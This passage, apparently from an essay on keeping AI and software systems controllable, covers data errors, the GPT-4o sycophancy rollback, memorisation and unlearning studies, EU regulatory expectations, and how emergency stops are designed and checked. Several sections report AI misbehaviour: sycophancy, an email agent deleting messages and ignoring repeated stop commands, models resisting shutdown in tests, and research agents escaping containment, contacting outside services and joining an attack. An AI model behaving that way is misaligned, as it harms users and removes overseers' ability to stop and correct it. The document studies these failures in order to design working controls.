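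Even correcting an error in the data can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose the payroll file understated incomes by a fifth, and many of the training examples came from it. People who earned €30,000 were recorded as earning €24,000, so the model learned to associate a recorded income of €24,000 with their repayment rate. If someone corrects the file without retraining the model, these customers will look richer than they did in training, and the model will underestimate their risk. Sculley and colleagues suggest freezing a copy of such data and switching to the new version only after testing it with the model.

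They also warn against repairing one model with another. If the lending model overstates young applicants' risk by three percentage points, the bank can fix the error quickly by adding a second model that subtracts three. But if somebody later corrects only the first model, the second will keep subtracting, and the bank will understate the risk by three points. To avoid this, the bank has to change both models at the same time.

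Other teams may also depend on a model without telling anyone. If the marketing department uses the lending scores to decide who gets a credit card offer, every change to the scores changes its mailing list. Restricting access to the scores, or using data lineage to trace where they go, reveals these teams before a change affects them.

The paper reports engineers' experience rather than measurements, and it predates today's large language models. OpenAI had much the same problem with one of these models ten years later.

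### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The updated model was sycophantic, not only flattering users but also validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company had recognised the problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the effect. On 28 April it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours, partly because the company wanted to avoid causing new faults. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reported that free users got the older version back first, and that on 29 April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expected paying users to follow later that day.

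According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One rewarded the model in training for replies that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the reward signal that had limited flattery.

OpenAI had tested the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required before release measured sycophancy, and the company released the update, a decision it has since called wrong. Operators can only predict the effects of a change that somebody has tested for, so they should also ask what nobody has measured.

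The rollback restored the earlier behaviour before OpenAI had fully worked out the cause. OpenAI could do this because it had kept the old version and ran the model on machines it controlled. It could not take back advice that people had already received and perhaps followed.

### What a model remembers about people

The bank can delete a customer from a database once it has found the entry. A neural network has no entry to delete, yet people can sometimes get it to reproduce personal details from its training data.

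Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, separate two things that people often confuse. A model has memorised a passage if it gives that passage an unusually high probability, which indicates that the weights contain information about it. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce a memorised passage. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each depending on the text before it:

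P(passage) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

If each token in a passage has a probability of 90 per cent, the model will reproduce a ten-token passage about 35 per cent of the time (0.9^10) and a fifty-token passage about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9^50).

A high probability can also mean that the passage is easy to guess. Cooper and colleagues therefore compare passages from the training data with similar ones that the model cannot have seen. The open model OLMo 2 32B correctly completed the last ten tokens of about 7.5 per cent of Wikipedia passages from its training data, but also of about 1.8 per cent of passages that were not in it. So roughly 24 per cent of what looked like memorisation was ordinary prediction. Extraction tests can also miss memorised text. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised passages from books but was so unlikely to produce them that no realistic number of attempts would extract them,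 so failing to extract a customer's address does not prove that the model doesn't contain it.

Studies of personal data have produced very different figures. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) took 483 e-mail addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (which identify computers on a network) from the public training data of the Pythia models. They gave each model up to 80 tokens of the text before each item. The largest model they tested completed 13.6 per cent of the items exactly, and the smallest 2.7 per cent. The largest did best with e-mail addresses, completing almost 20 per cent of them but only about 3 per cent of ordinary US phone numbers.

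Some of those addresses may have been easy to guess. If the prompt names Anna Schmidt and her employer, a model can work out her e-mail address without having seen it. Luo, Chen and colleagues tested this in 32 languages in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026). The largest model they tested completed 1.08 per cent of e-mail addresses and 0.23 per cent of phone numbers. The rates fell to almost zero when they left out cases in which the prompt already contained much of the answer, such as a fax number that differed from the phone number by one digit.

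*Leak It* (2026) uses a different control and finds much more leakage. It gave the largest Pythia model from Subramani's study 32 attempts at producing an e-mail address or phone number from each of 500 documents. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the correct address or number after text from that document but not after text from elsewhere. By this standard, 83 documents (16.6 per cent) leaked. The control excludes addresses so common that the model produces them after any text, but not those it can guess from a name in the document's text, so it doesn't fully answer Luo and colleagues. The two studies also used different models and training data.

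Repetition explains some of the variation between passages. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers have overstated the threat from verbatim memorisation, especially for data that appears fewer than four times in the training text. A private person mentioned on a single web page probably faces little risk from a model trained on trillions of words.

An attacker can sometimes extract training data without knowing the text that came before it. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) describes prompting the model GPT-J-6B 5,000 times with a blank e-mail header. The replies contained on average 374 different addresses from the energy company Enron's e-mails in the training data. In ordinary use the risk looks smaller. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, found that everyday sentences drew out far less training text than the openings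 of training documents did. With no prompt at all, the models often reproduced as much training text as they did under attack, but most of it was licences, computer code and templates.

The bank and the hospital should worry more about fine-tuning a model on their own records. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on clinical data reproduced protected health information, and that more passes through the data led to more memorisation. A hospital that has fine-tuned a model on patient files should therefore assume the model contains patient data until tests give good reason to think otherwise. It should list the model in its data inventory, with an access list as strict as the one for the files.

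### Removing data after training

The surest way to remove a person's data from a model is to delete it from the training set and retrain from scratch. Retraining may take minutes for a lending model built from a table of past loans, but for a large language model it can be so expensive that developers look for alternatives.

Machine unlearning is the attempt to get the same result by adjusting the existing weights. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes its traditional goal as a model that behaves exactly like one retrained without the data. A common method is to train the model further to make it less likely to produce the unwanted text, while also training it on other examples to preserve its general abilities.

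Training a model not to readily give out information is easier than removing the information. *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* (2026) notes that such training may change how the model retrieves a fact without eliminating it, so that a rephrased question brings the fact back. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) criticises the usual tests because they use only straightforward questions and include no attempt to recover the information through clever prompting. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports recovering supposedly forgotten information from the scores a model gives to possible next words, without access to its inner workings.

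Training on more data does not solve the problem either. Barmina and colleagues compared a model with a successor that a Danish project had trained on another 30 billion tokens, and found only a modest reduction in word-for-word copying of long passages from the original data.

Unlearning can still make an ordinary user less likely to come across someone's phone number. But if the bank has only done that, it should not tell the customer that it has deleted the number. An organisation that expects many deletion requests can divide its training data among, say, ten smaller models and average their predictions. Each request then requires retraining only one of the ten, though splitting the data usually makes the predictions somewhat less accurate.

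### What European regulators expect

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024) brings together the data protection regulators of the EU's member states. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, it said that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a trained model's parameters, and that regulators have to examine each model individually. Hamburg's regulator had argued in July that large language models do not store any personal data.

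A model is anonymous, and so outside the GDPR, only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract a person's data directly from it or obtain that data through queries, even by accident. The test covers any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. It must be met for every person in the training data, so a low average chance is not enough. If a model trained on 200,000 applicants reveals the details of 1 per cent of them, 2,000 people are affected.

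The organisation has to document why it considers a model anonymous, including which attacks it has tested. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack. Regulators may expect less of a model that only employees can use than of one that anybody can download. If the documents do not convince regulators, they can find that the organisation has failed to demonstrate compliance, as it is required to do, even if nobody has extracted any data from the model.

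The opinion lists unlearning among the measures that may help, along with output filters and a way for people to report that a model has reproduced their data, but doesn't make it compulsory. A regulator can fine an organisation that trained a model unlawfully, order it to erase part or all of the training data or, where proportionate, order it to erase the model itself. Retraining the model may be enough to avoid having to erase it.

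The opinion guides regulators rather than laying down fixed rules. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and expects national regulators to differ. A bank operating in several countries should plan for the strictest regulator.

### Keeping the data outside the model

The bank can often avoid the problem by not training on personal data. A chatbot that answers questions about customers' accounts can use retrieval instead. When a customer asks a question, the chatbot looks up the relevant records and passes them to a language model, which uses the facts in them to write the reply.

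| | Data in the weights | Data in a database |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one person's data | Testing with prompts, which may miss it | Searching by customer number |
| Correcting an error | Retraining, or a filter that hides the error | Changing the entry |
| Deleting it | Retraining without it | Deleting the entry and its copies |
| Limiting who sees it | Limiting access to the whole model | Setting permissions for each record |

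The bank still has to delete the copies. Retrieval systems usually keep a search index and may also store past conversations and ready-made answers to common questions. If the bank deletes a customer from the database but not from the index, the chatbot may keep quoting the old entry. The inventory should list all these stores, and a deletion request should reach each of them.

Retrieval cannot replace training when the purpose is to learn a pattern. The lending model has to learn from people who repaid and people who didn't in order to predict who will repay. A points table calculated from 100,000 past loans contains hardly anything about any one borrower, since removing that borrower would barely change the scores. A model with millions of weights can store far more detail about individuals, which is another reason to choose the smaller model when both work.

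### Systems that belong to a supplier

When the bank buys a model as an online service, it can usually change the instructions, the filters and the threshold, but only the supplier can change the weights, and it can do so against the bank's wishes. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and later withdrew the update. Users didn't choose either change, and OpenAI admits that its release notes contained too little information about the changes.

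The bank therefore has to secure by contract what it cannot do itself:

- a fixed version of the model, and enough notice of any change to test the new one;
- the right to return to the previous version for a stated period;
- control points that the bank's own operators can use without asking the supplier;
- information about the training data and the results of tests for memorisation;
- the export of the bank's data, settings and logs in a format that another supplier can use;
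- the deletion of the bank's data at the end, including any model fine-tuned on it;
- compensation and help if a court or regulator finds the model unlawful.

The last item follows from the EDPB's opinion. An organisation that uses someone else's model should make an appropriate check that the developer did not train it on unlawfully processed data, for instance by looking at the data's sources and any rulings against the developer. *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* also advises customers to seek contractual protection, because a ruling against the developer may disrupt their own operations.

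Small customers may not get these terms from a large supplier, and no contract helps much if the supplier goes bankrupt. Customers therefore benefit from making the model easy to replace. Sculley and colleagues recommend placing bought software behind a common interface. If all forty of the bank's programs send their requests to the supplier through one component that the bank owns, the bank can switch suppliers by rewriting only that component. It would still have to repeat its tests, because two language models can respond quite differently to the same instructions.

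### Models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish the weights of their models for anyone to download, which gives the bank more control. It can run the model on its own machines, fine-tune it, and keep the same version for as long as it likes, because the developer cannot switch it off. But the bank also has to find and install corrections itself.

The developer loses control at the same moment. It can publish a better version and ask people to delete the old one, but it cannot reach the copies on their machines or the models they have made from those copies. After the GPT-4o rollback, Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute pointed out that OpenAI could not have rolled back an open-source model in the same way. A regulator can order the developer to erase its own copy, but other people's copies would remain.

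An organisation that fine-tunes a model on customers' records should treat publishing the weights like publishing the records, unless it has strong evidence that nobody can extract the records from the weights. Researchers may later find better extraction methods and try them on a model published today.

### Does the ban exclude useful systems?

If the ban required full understanding, it would exclude every large language model, most software that recognises tumours in scans, and probably many old programs that banks depend on. Some ethicists accept some of these exclusions. *When Doctors and AI Interact* argues for prohibiting "black box" systems that allow neither meaningful human control nor any explanation. But in medicine, Merck KGaA's own field, doctors have long relied on drugs such as lithium that nobody fully understands, because trials show what the drugs do and doctors can stop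 prescribing them.

Even full understanding of a system wouldn't guarantee control over it, as the supplier's sealed table shows. *Let Me Take Over* warns that complete transparency may be neither possible nor desirable, and that an explanation alone doesn't let people contest a decision.

If the ban instead applies to systems that people can't alter predictably, the bank could use a language model for tasks it has tested, such as drafting letters for a clerk to check. It would have to reject a model that keeps learning from live applications without saving earlier versions, because nobody could test or reverse a change. It would also have to replace the old ledger program. That could be very expensive, but the risk of relying on a program that people are afraid to change grows as the last people who know it retire.

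The bank may not need a complex system. Under Algo.Rules, organisations should check whether a simpler system could achieve the goal without a significant loss of quality. In her well-known 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that when the data consists of meaningful columns, such as age and income, simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones. Her main example was COMPAS, commercial software that American courts use to predict reoffending. A few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS.

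Later evidence supports her only in part. In 2021 Gunnarsson and colleagues compared credit scoring methods and found that deep neural networks did no better than shallower ones. XGBoost did best, but it adds up many decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it, and the result is also hard to understand. In 2025 Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN, a neural network trained in advance on millions of artificial tables, outperformed tree-based methods on tables with up to 10,000 rows.

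A bank can use its own figures to decide whether a simpler model is worth the money. Suppose that at the same approval rate, 4.2 per cent of borrowers default with a points table and 4.0 per cent with a complex model. On 10,000 loans a year, the points table leads to 20 more defaults, which at €4,000 each cost the bank €80,000. The bank might well pay that for a system its staff can correct in an afternoon. It doesn't have this choice for tasks that involve speech or free text, such as transcribing a meeting, because a points table can't do them.

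Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside neural networks, may narrow the gap. In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a pattern of activity in one of its models that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When they amplified it, the model brought the bridge into unrelated answers. In 2025 they traced some of the steps behind another model's answers, and found the results satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Similar techniques may help with unlearning. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Muhamed and colleagues that detects unwanted knowledge as the model uses it and suppresses it. Researchers can make some targeted changes whose effects they partly understand, but an operator still has to test each change because nobody can yet explain everything that a large model does.

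Merck KGaA itself uses systems that would fail a test of full understanding. In December 2023 it launched AIDDISON, drug discovery software that uses generative AI to propose new molecules. One of the company's data units has more than 700 projects in constant development, too many to assess individually, so it scores their ethical risk automatically. The company evidently does not think its Code bans every system it cannot fully explain. Its practice is weaker evidence of what the Code means than the Code's text, since a company can break its own rules, but here the two agree.

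## Building a stop that works

A bank that finds a fault in its lending model may need weeks to correct the data, retrain the model and test the result. Until then it has to stop using the model. The Code of Digital Ethics requires that this always be possible, but some ways of stopping a system cause damage of their own. Engineers who build heavy machinery have more exact terms for the different kinds of stop than ethicists do.

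### Three kinds of stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. They translate fairly well to software.

| Category | Machine | Software |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off at once and the machine coasts to a halt | An operator ends the program immediately, whatever it is doing |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it is still | The program takes no new work, finishes or reverses the work in hand, then ends |
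| 2 | The machine brakes under power and the power stays on | The program takes no new work but stays loaded and ready to continue |

It is sometimes safer to keep the power on long enough to brake a machine than to cut it at once. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time after the power goes off, while a motor that brakes it can stop it in a few seconds. For an emergency stop, the standard allows categories 0 and 1, depending on the machine's risks. It rules out category 2, which leaves the power on, because the machine could start moving again.

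Ending a program immediately can leave its work half done. Suppose an insurer's software marks a claim as paid and then instructs the bank to send the money. If the program ends between these two steps, the records show a payment that the claimant never receives. Databases guard against this with transactions, which are groups of operations that either all take effect or all fail. But the bank transfer happens outside the insurer's database, so no transaction covers both steps. The insurer needs a category 1 stop, with a time limit after which the program ends regardless, since a faulty program may never finish.

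A category 2 stop halts a machine but leaves its power on. The software equivalent is to pause a program without ending it, which is useful for finding out what went wrong because whatever the program held in memory disappears when it ends. For machines, an emergency stop must end with the power off. That is a good rule for software too, because a paused program that still has its passwords can act again if a person or another program resumes it.

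Unlike a saw, software may also restart automatically after someone stops it. Many data centres use supervising programs that restart any other program that ends unexpectedly, which is helpful after a crash. An engineer who ends the claims software without changing the supervisor's settings may find it running again within seconds.

### What to stop

Suppose the insurer's system decides 200 claims an hour, day and night. It approves 140 and rejects 60. Since a faulty update, 25 of those 60 rejections have been wrong. The insurer could stop one function by holding all rejections until a person has checked them. It could take away the system's power to act, so that the system still produces recommendations but can't send letters or move money. Or it could shut down the whole system.

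Holding back rejections lets the 140 correct approvals an hour continue. It also gives staff 60 files an hour to check, which would occupy ten people around the clock at ten minutes a file. Shutting everything down delays all 200 claims. The delay hardly matters for a lost suitcase, but a family with a burst pipe may need the money that day.

The narrow stop is better only if the insurer knows that the fault affects nothing else, and early on it usually doesn't know. The update that wrongly rejects claims may also approve fraudulent ones, which nobody complains about. It is therefore sensible to stop more functions than necessary at first and switch each one back on once staff confirm that the fault doesn't affect it.

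Each of these stops may need several control points. ISO/IEC use "span of control" for the set of control points that serves a particular purpose. To hold back rejections, the insurer has to intercept the decision, the queue of letters waiting for the printer and the message in the customer's app. If it forgets the queue, people will keep getting rejections that the insurer believes it has stopped. The insurer should list the control points for each stop in advance, because staff in a hurry will probably miss one.

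### How fast it has to be

If staff take 20 hours to notice the wrongful rejections, 3 to decide what to do and 1 to stop the system, it wrongly rejects 25 × 24 = 600 people. Three improvements would have very different effects:

| Improvement | Hours until the stop | People wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 600 |
| Stopping in half an hour | 23.5 | about 588 |
| Deciding in one hour | 22 | 550 |
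| Noticing within one hour | 5 | 125 |

Halving the stopping time spares about 12 people, while noticing the problem within an hour spares 475. Monitoring is therefore the better investment, as with the bank's lending software. Once the insurer has that monitoring, the decision takes three of the remaining five hours, so it is the next thing to improve.

Other organisations may detect a problem quickly but fail to stop the system. On 20 September 2026 one of OpenAI's research models, which was supposed to have no internet access during training, sent questions to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone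 stopped it by hand. Detection took at most 18 of about 168 minutes, so faster monitoring would have saved very little time, whereas a working shutdown could have prevented most of the remaining run.

An organisation can only tell which of these cases it resembles by timing its own incidents. How quickly it must be able to stop a system depends on the system. The insurer can tolerate a stop that takes an hour, but a trading firm can lose a fortune in that time, as Knight Capital did.

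### Where the control point sits

People mostly direct AI agents by typing messages, so when something goes wrong they type "stop". In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, reported on X that this had failed. She was using OpenClaw, a free program that lets a language model operate a person's computer and accounts. She had told her agent to suggest which e-mails to delete or archive and to wait for her approval. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program condensed the conversation to make room, and by her account the instruction to wait got lost. The agent started deleting e-mails and kept going after she told it several times from her phone to stop. She had to run to the computer and end the program there.

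This is one user's account, but it fits what engineers know about such agents. The model processes a request to stop like any other text in the conversation. It may receive the request only after finishing a batch of actions, and may then misinterpret it. Ending the program worked because it did not depend on the model's interpretation. A stop command therefore belongs in the software around the model, where that software can stop the agent as soon as the command arrives.

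A control point inside each program has a different weakness, since every programmer has to remember to build one. OpenAI, whose researchers write many separate programs that use its models, has moved the stop out of these programs and into shared infrastructure, with a system described in its *Control Room*. *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains how the system works. When the monitoring system determines that a job must stop, it sends the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses the request if it doesn't.

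A stop takes effect up to 35 seconds after the decision. The delay comes from a cache, a temporary store of recent answers, which the software uses so it doesn't have to check permission every time. Keeping answers for less time makes the stop faster but requires more checks. If 10,000 agents are working constantly and each answer stays valid for 35 seconds, Control Room has to handle about 290 checks a second. If each answer stays valid for one second, the number rises to 10,000. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero.

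The insurer could also put a control point where the system's decisions take effect. If the payment service and the letter printer reject the system's instructions, it can't do much harm, however badly it behaves. This works even when nobody understands the system, but the insurer has to know every route through which the system affects the outside world. Data lineage and access lists help to find those routes.

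### Keeping the stop independent

ISO/IEC treat a controllable AI system as two systems, one that does the work and an external one that controls it. An organisation that follows this model will not put the only stop button on the claims system's own administration page, because the page may freeze along with the system.

The specification lists some reasons why a system may no longer respond to instructions: interrupted communication, a defect, a shortage of resources and security problems. The insurer can check whether its stop would still work in each case. If the claims software uses up all the memory on its server, a stop program on the same server may be unable to start. If engineers log in to the stop through the company network, a network failure will lock them out. An attacker who steals the administrator's password for the claims system should not be able to use it to disable the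 stop.

In tests, some AI models have interfered with attempts to switch them off, which is another reason to keep the stop beyond the reach of the system it controls.

The designer also has to decide what happens when the stop breaks. If the stop works by sending a command, the command never arrives when the connection breaks and the system carries on, whereas a system that needs continuing permission to run will stop. Control Room follows the second principle. 凤凰网 reports that if Control Room fails, or if someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all affected requests until the service is working again.

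This safeguard also causes downtime. If the permission service is down 0.1 per cent of the time, everything that depends on it will also be down for almost nine hours a year. A research laboratory or an insurer can accept that. It would be a terrible design for a ventilator, where stopping is the danger and the safe state is to keep pumping air while an alarm alerts the nurse.

### Who may use it

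Mackert, who was Deutsche Telekom's chief compliance officer until July 2021, calls for an emergency button for all AI systems, whether they detect tumours or plan network repairs. She also notes that the company's guidelines require it to define who is responsible for each AI system, which experts consider almost impossible in practice. Deciding who may press the button is easier, because that person doesn't need to be responsible for the whole system or understand why it failed.

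At the insurer, the people who can stop the system should include those who will see a problem first. Complaints staff may notice a run of strange rejections hours before an engineer does. They could be allowed to hold back rejections for an hour, while the engineer on duty can shut down the whole system. Someone must be available at night and during holidays, since the system runs then too.

A stop that many people can use will sometimes be used needlessly, so a company may want to require a second person's approval. Suppose getting approval takes half an hour at night. In a real emergency, the system would wrongly reject another 12 or 13 people during the wait. A needless stop of an hour would delay about 200 claims. If the insurer considers one wrongful rejection as bad as 50 delayed claims, the half-hour wait is as bad as 12.5 × 50 = 625 delays, or about three needless stops. Requiring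 approval is then worthwhile only if it prevents more than about three needless stops for every real emergency. That threshold could be lower for a system that controls a power station, where a needless stop could leave a city without electricity.

The stop also needs protection from outsiders. An account that can only stop the system, not read data or change settings, is much less useful to a thief than an administrator's account. Someone could still use it to shut the insurer down for ransom, so the insurer should limit where people can log in from and record each use. Staff who are allowed to stop a system may still not dare to do so.

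### Work in progress, copies and delegated tasks

A stop cannot undo everything a system has already done, and ISO/IEC warn that some side effects on its surroundings are permanent.

The insurer can make more of its system's actions reversible by delaying them. If it holds each rejection letter for two days before posting it, none of the 600 wrongful rejections will have been sent when staff stop the system after 24 hours. Staff can remove those letters from the queue, and the claimants lose at most some time. Claimants who were rejected correctly also hear two days later, which does little harm. Delaying payments would hurt people who need the money, so the insurer might delay only unusually large ones.

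Stopping a model's output may also leave other programs running. If an agent has started a program to copy a million files, the copying can continue without the model. Control Room stops the model from producing more text and instructions. An organisation that adopts a similar design needs a second control point to stop the programs its agents have already started.

A stop command becomes less reliable as the number of copies grows. If the claims software runs on 40 servers and the command reaches each one 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then in about a third of emergencies at least one copy will keep rejecting people (1 − 0.99^40 ≈ 0.33). Requiring every copy to renew its permission to run avoids this, because a copy that receives no renewal stops.

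AI agents can number in the thousands, too many for anyone to stop one at a time. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reports that thousands of OpenAI's agents broke out of their closed test environment in July 2026, and that hundreds took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. The incident led OpenAI to tighten its controls. OpenAI also had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics.

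Agents and ordinary software also pass tasks on. The claims system might ask a supplier's service to check for fraud, book a surveyor for next Tuesday and schedule a reminder for the end of the month. These tasks go ahead even if the claims system is off. The insurer can label each task with the numbers of the claim and the job that created it, so that an operator can cancel everything that came from that job. Suppliers have to support these cancellations, so the insurer should agree on them with suppliers in advance. The insurer can also set tasks to expire unless the claims system confirms them, so that forgotten ones end on their own.

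### Checking that it has stopped

A "stopped" message on the screen shows only that some program displayed it. Under the technical specification, operators can observe a system by requesting information from it, receiving signals it sends, or watching what it does. The first two methods depend on the system reporting its own state correctly, so the insurer should confirm a stop by checking the system's effects, such as whether payments are still reaching the bank and letters are still leaving the printer.

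How long staff have to watch depends on how busy the system normally is. If decisions come at random times at an average rate of r an hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours while the system is still running is

P(no decisions) = e^(−rt)

If claims arrive at random at an average rate of r an hour, the chance that a running system makes no decisions for t hours is e^(−rt), which falls to 1 per cent when rt is about 4.6. At 200 decisions an hour, that takes less than a minute and a half. A system for rare marine claims that makes six decisions an hour would have to be silent for 46 minutes. The insurer can save time by submitting a test claim and checking that nothing happens to it. If the software runs on several servers, each one needs its own test, because a claim sent to a stopped server doesn't show whether the others have stopped.

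Outsiders may see activity that the operator has missed. In September the research firm Transluce said it had found evidence that an OpenAI agent might have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on the 19th and 20th of that month. Kahn reports that OpenAI had not responded to questions about this, and that it was unclear whether the company's own report covered everything. An organisation that has stopped a system with access to the outside world should give outsiders an easy way to report signs that it is still running.

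### Who may restart it

On a machine that follows the standard, releasing the emergency button only makes a restart possible. Someone must then give a separate command to start the machine. Software should work the same way. If the claims system resumes automatically when its server restarts, a power cut may undo the insurer's stop.

It makes sense to let one person stop a system but require more than one to restart it, because a needless stop wastes some hours, while restarting too early brings the harm back. The people who approve the restart should preferably not be those whose targets suffer from the delay.

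The insurer also needs evidence that the fault has gone. Before the stop, one in eight decisions was wrong. If the fault were still there and the insurer checked 50 new decisions by hand, it would have only about a one in 800 chance of finding no errors (0.875^50 ≈ 0.0013). But the repair may have introduced a rarer fault. If one decision in a hundred is now wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 50 decisions is about 60 per cent (0.99^50 ≈ 0.61). The insurer should therefore restart with a small share of the claims, keep checking, and agree beforehand how many errors will lead to another stop.

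OpenAI has restarted its most advanced training twice. The first pause began in late July 2026 and lasted two weeks. In August the company announced tighter security and monitoring, but the incident of 20 September still happened, so those measures were not enough to make a restart safe. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

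OpenAI set two conditions for the second restart. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap, and its testers had to attack the system again to look for others. These conditions are better than a fixed two-week wait, because waiting alone doesn't fix the problem. The model involved did not continue. TechSpot reported that the company planned a new training run with improvements to the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend.

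On 28 September, while the pause was still on, OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any advanced training run of this kind. OpenAI's aspiration is for these to be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that the aviation and nuclear industries use. In those industries an outside regulator usually examines the argument, but OpenAI set its own conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them.

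OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the resulting arrangements. Training now takes place without an internet connection, and OpenAI's strongest models continually try to break through the barriers. If the monitoring system detects that a model has reached the internet, it automatically stops the job and calls the security staff. OpenAI relies on containment and monitoring because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm, as 日本時事新聞 reports. Control Room covers all research with the most advanced models. The services OpenAI sells to the public run on a different set-up with its own way of shutting down a model, so the 35 seconds do not measure how fast OpenAI could withdraw a model from its customers.

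### What the law requires

European law requires a stop in at least three areas, and means something different by it in each.

| | Trading algorithms | High-risk AI systems | Smart contracts for sharing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Delegated Regulation 2017/589, Article 12 | AI Act, Article 14 | Data Act, Article 36 |
| What stops | Orders that the market has not yet filled | The system | Further transactions |
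| Speed | Immediately | Not specified | Not specified |
| Afterwards | Completed trades stand | The system is in a safe state | Records of past operations remain available |
| Applies from | January 2018 | December 2027 or August 2028 | September 2025 |

The rule for trading is the most precise. An investment firm that trades by algorithm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders on every trading venue it uses. It must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client behind each order, so that it can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest. At all times, its compliance staff must have direct access to this "kill functionality" or be able to reach someone who has it. Trading venues must have a similar function on their own systems, which a firm can ask them to use if it can't cancel its orders itself.

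Cancelling orders does not reverse trades, so it would have been little help to Knight Capital, whose orders turned into trades almost at once. Article 15 of the same regulation is closer to what Knight needed. It requires a limit on how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy. When the algorithm reaches the limit, the system must switch itself off, even if no one has noticed a problem, and stay off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

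Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can intervene or use a "stop" button or similar procedure. The system must halt "in a safe state", which is closer to a category 1 stop than to cutting the power immediately. The people overseeing it must also be able to override or reverse a single output. But the article requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, and it sets no time limit. A provider could argue, perhaps correctly, that an hour is fast enough for a claims system.

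The EU postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws. The first group includes software that assesses people's creditworthiness, so it covers the bank's lending system. It also includes systems used to decide on public benefits, or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. It does not include systems that handle claims on private household policies, even though a wrongful rejection may hurt the claimant as much as a refused loan.

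U.S. lawmakers were working in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

Article 36 of the Data Act requires smart contracts for data-sharing agreements to contain internal functions that can stop, interrupt or reset them. A smart contract is a program that carries out an agreement automatically when certain conditions are met. It often runs on a blockchain, a shared record kept by many computers at once. No single company can switch those computers off, so it may be impossible to stop the contract from outside the program. Designers have to get the internal stop right before they release the contract, because they may be unable to add one later. Article 36 also requires strict access control, since anyone who can reach these functions can halt the agreement for every party.

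This duty may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed deleting Article 36 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of simplifications. A company that sells smart contracts should check whether the article is still in force. Even without the article, the parties to a data-sharing agreement have good reason to want a way to stop the contract. If a faulty contract keeps releasing customers' records to the wrong recipient, the only other remedy may be to cut off the data at its source.

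## Carrying on safely after a stop

Being able to stop a system is of little use to an organisation that cannot manage without it. Suppose a benefits office uses software to decide 3,000 claims a day. An engineer can switch it off in a minute, but if staff cannot decide the claims themselves, thousands of people will soon be short of rent money. When the software starts making mistakes, the director may therefore leave it running.

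### How an organisation comes to depend on a system

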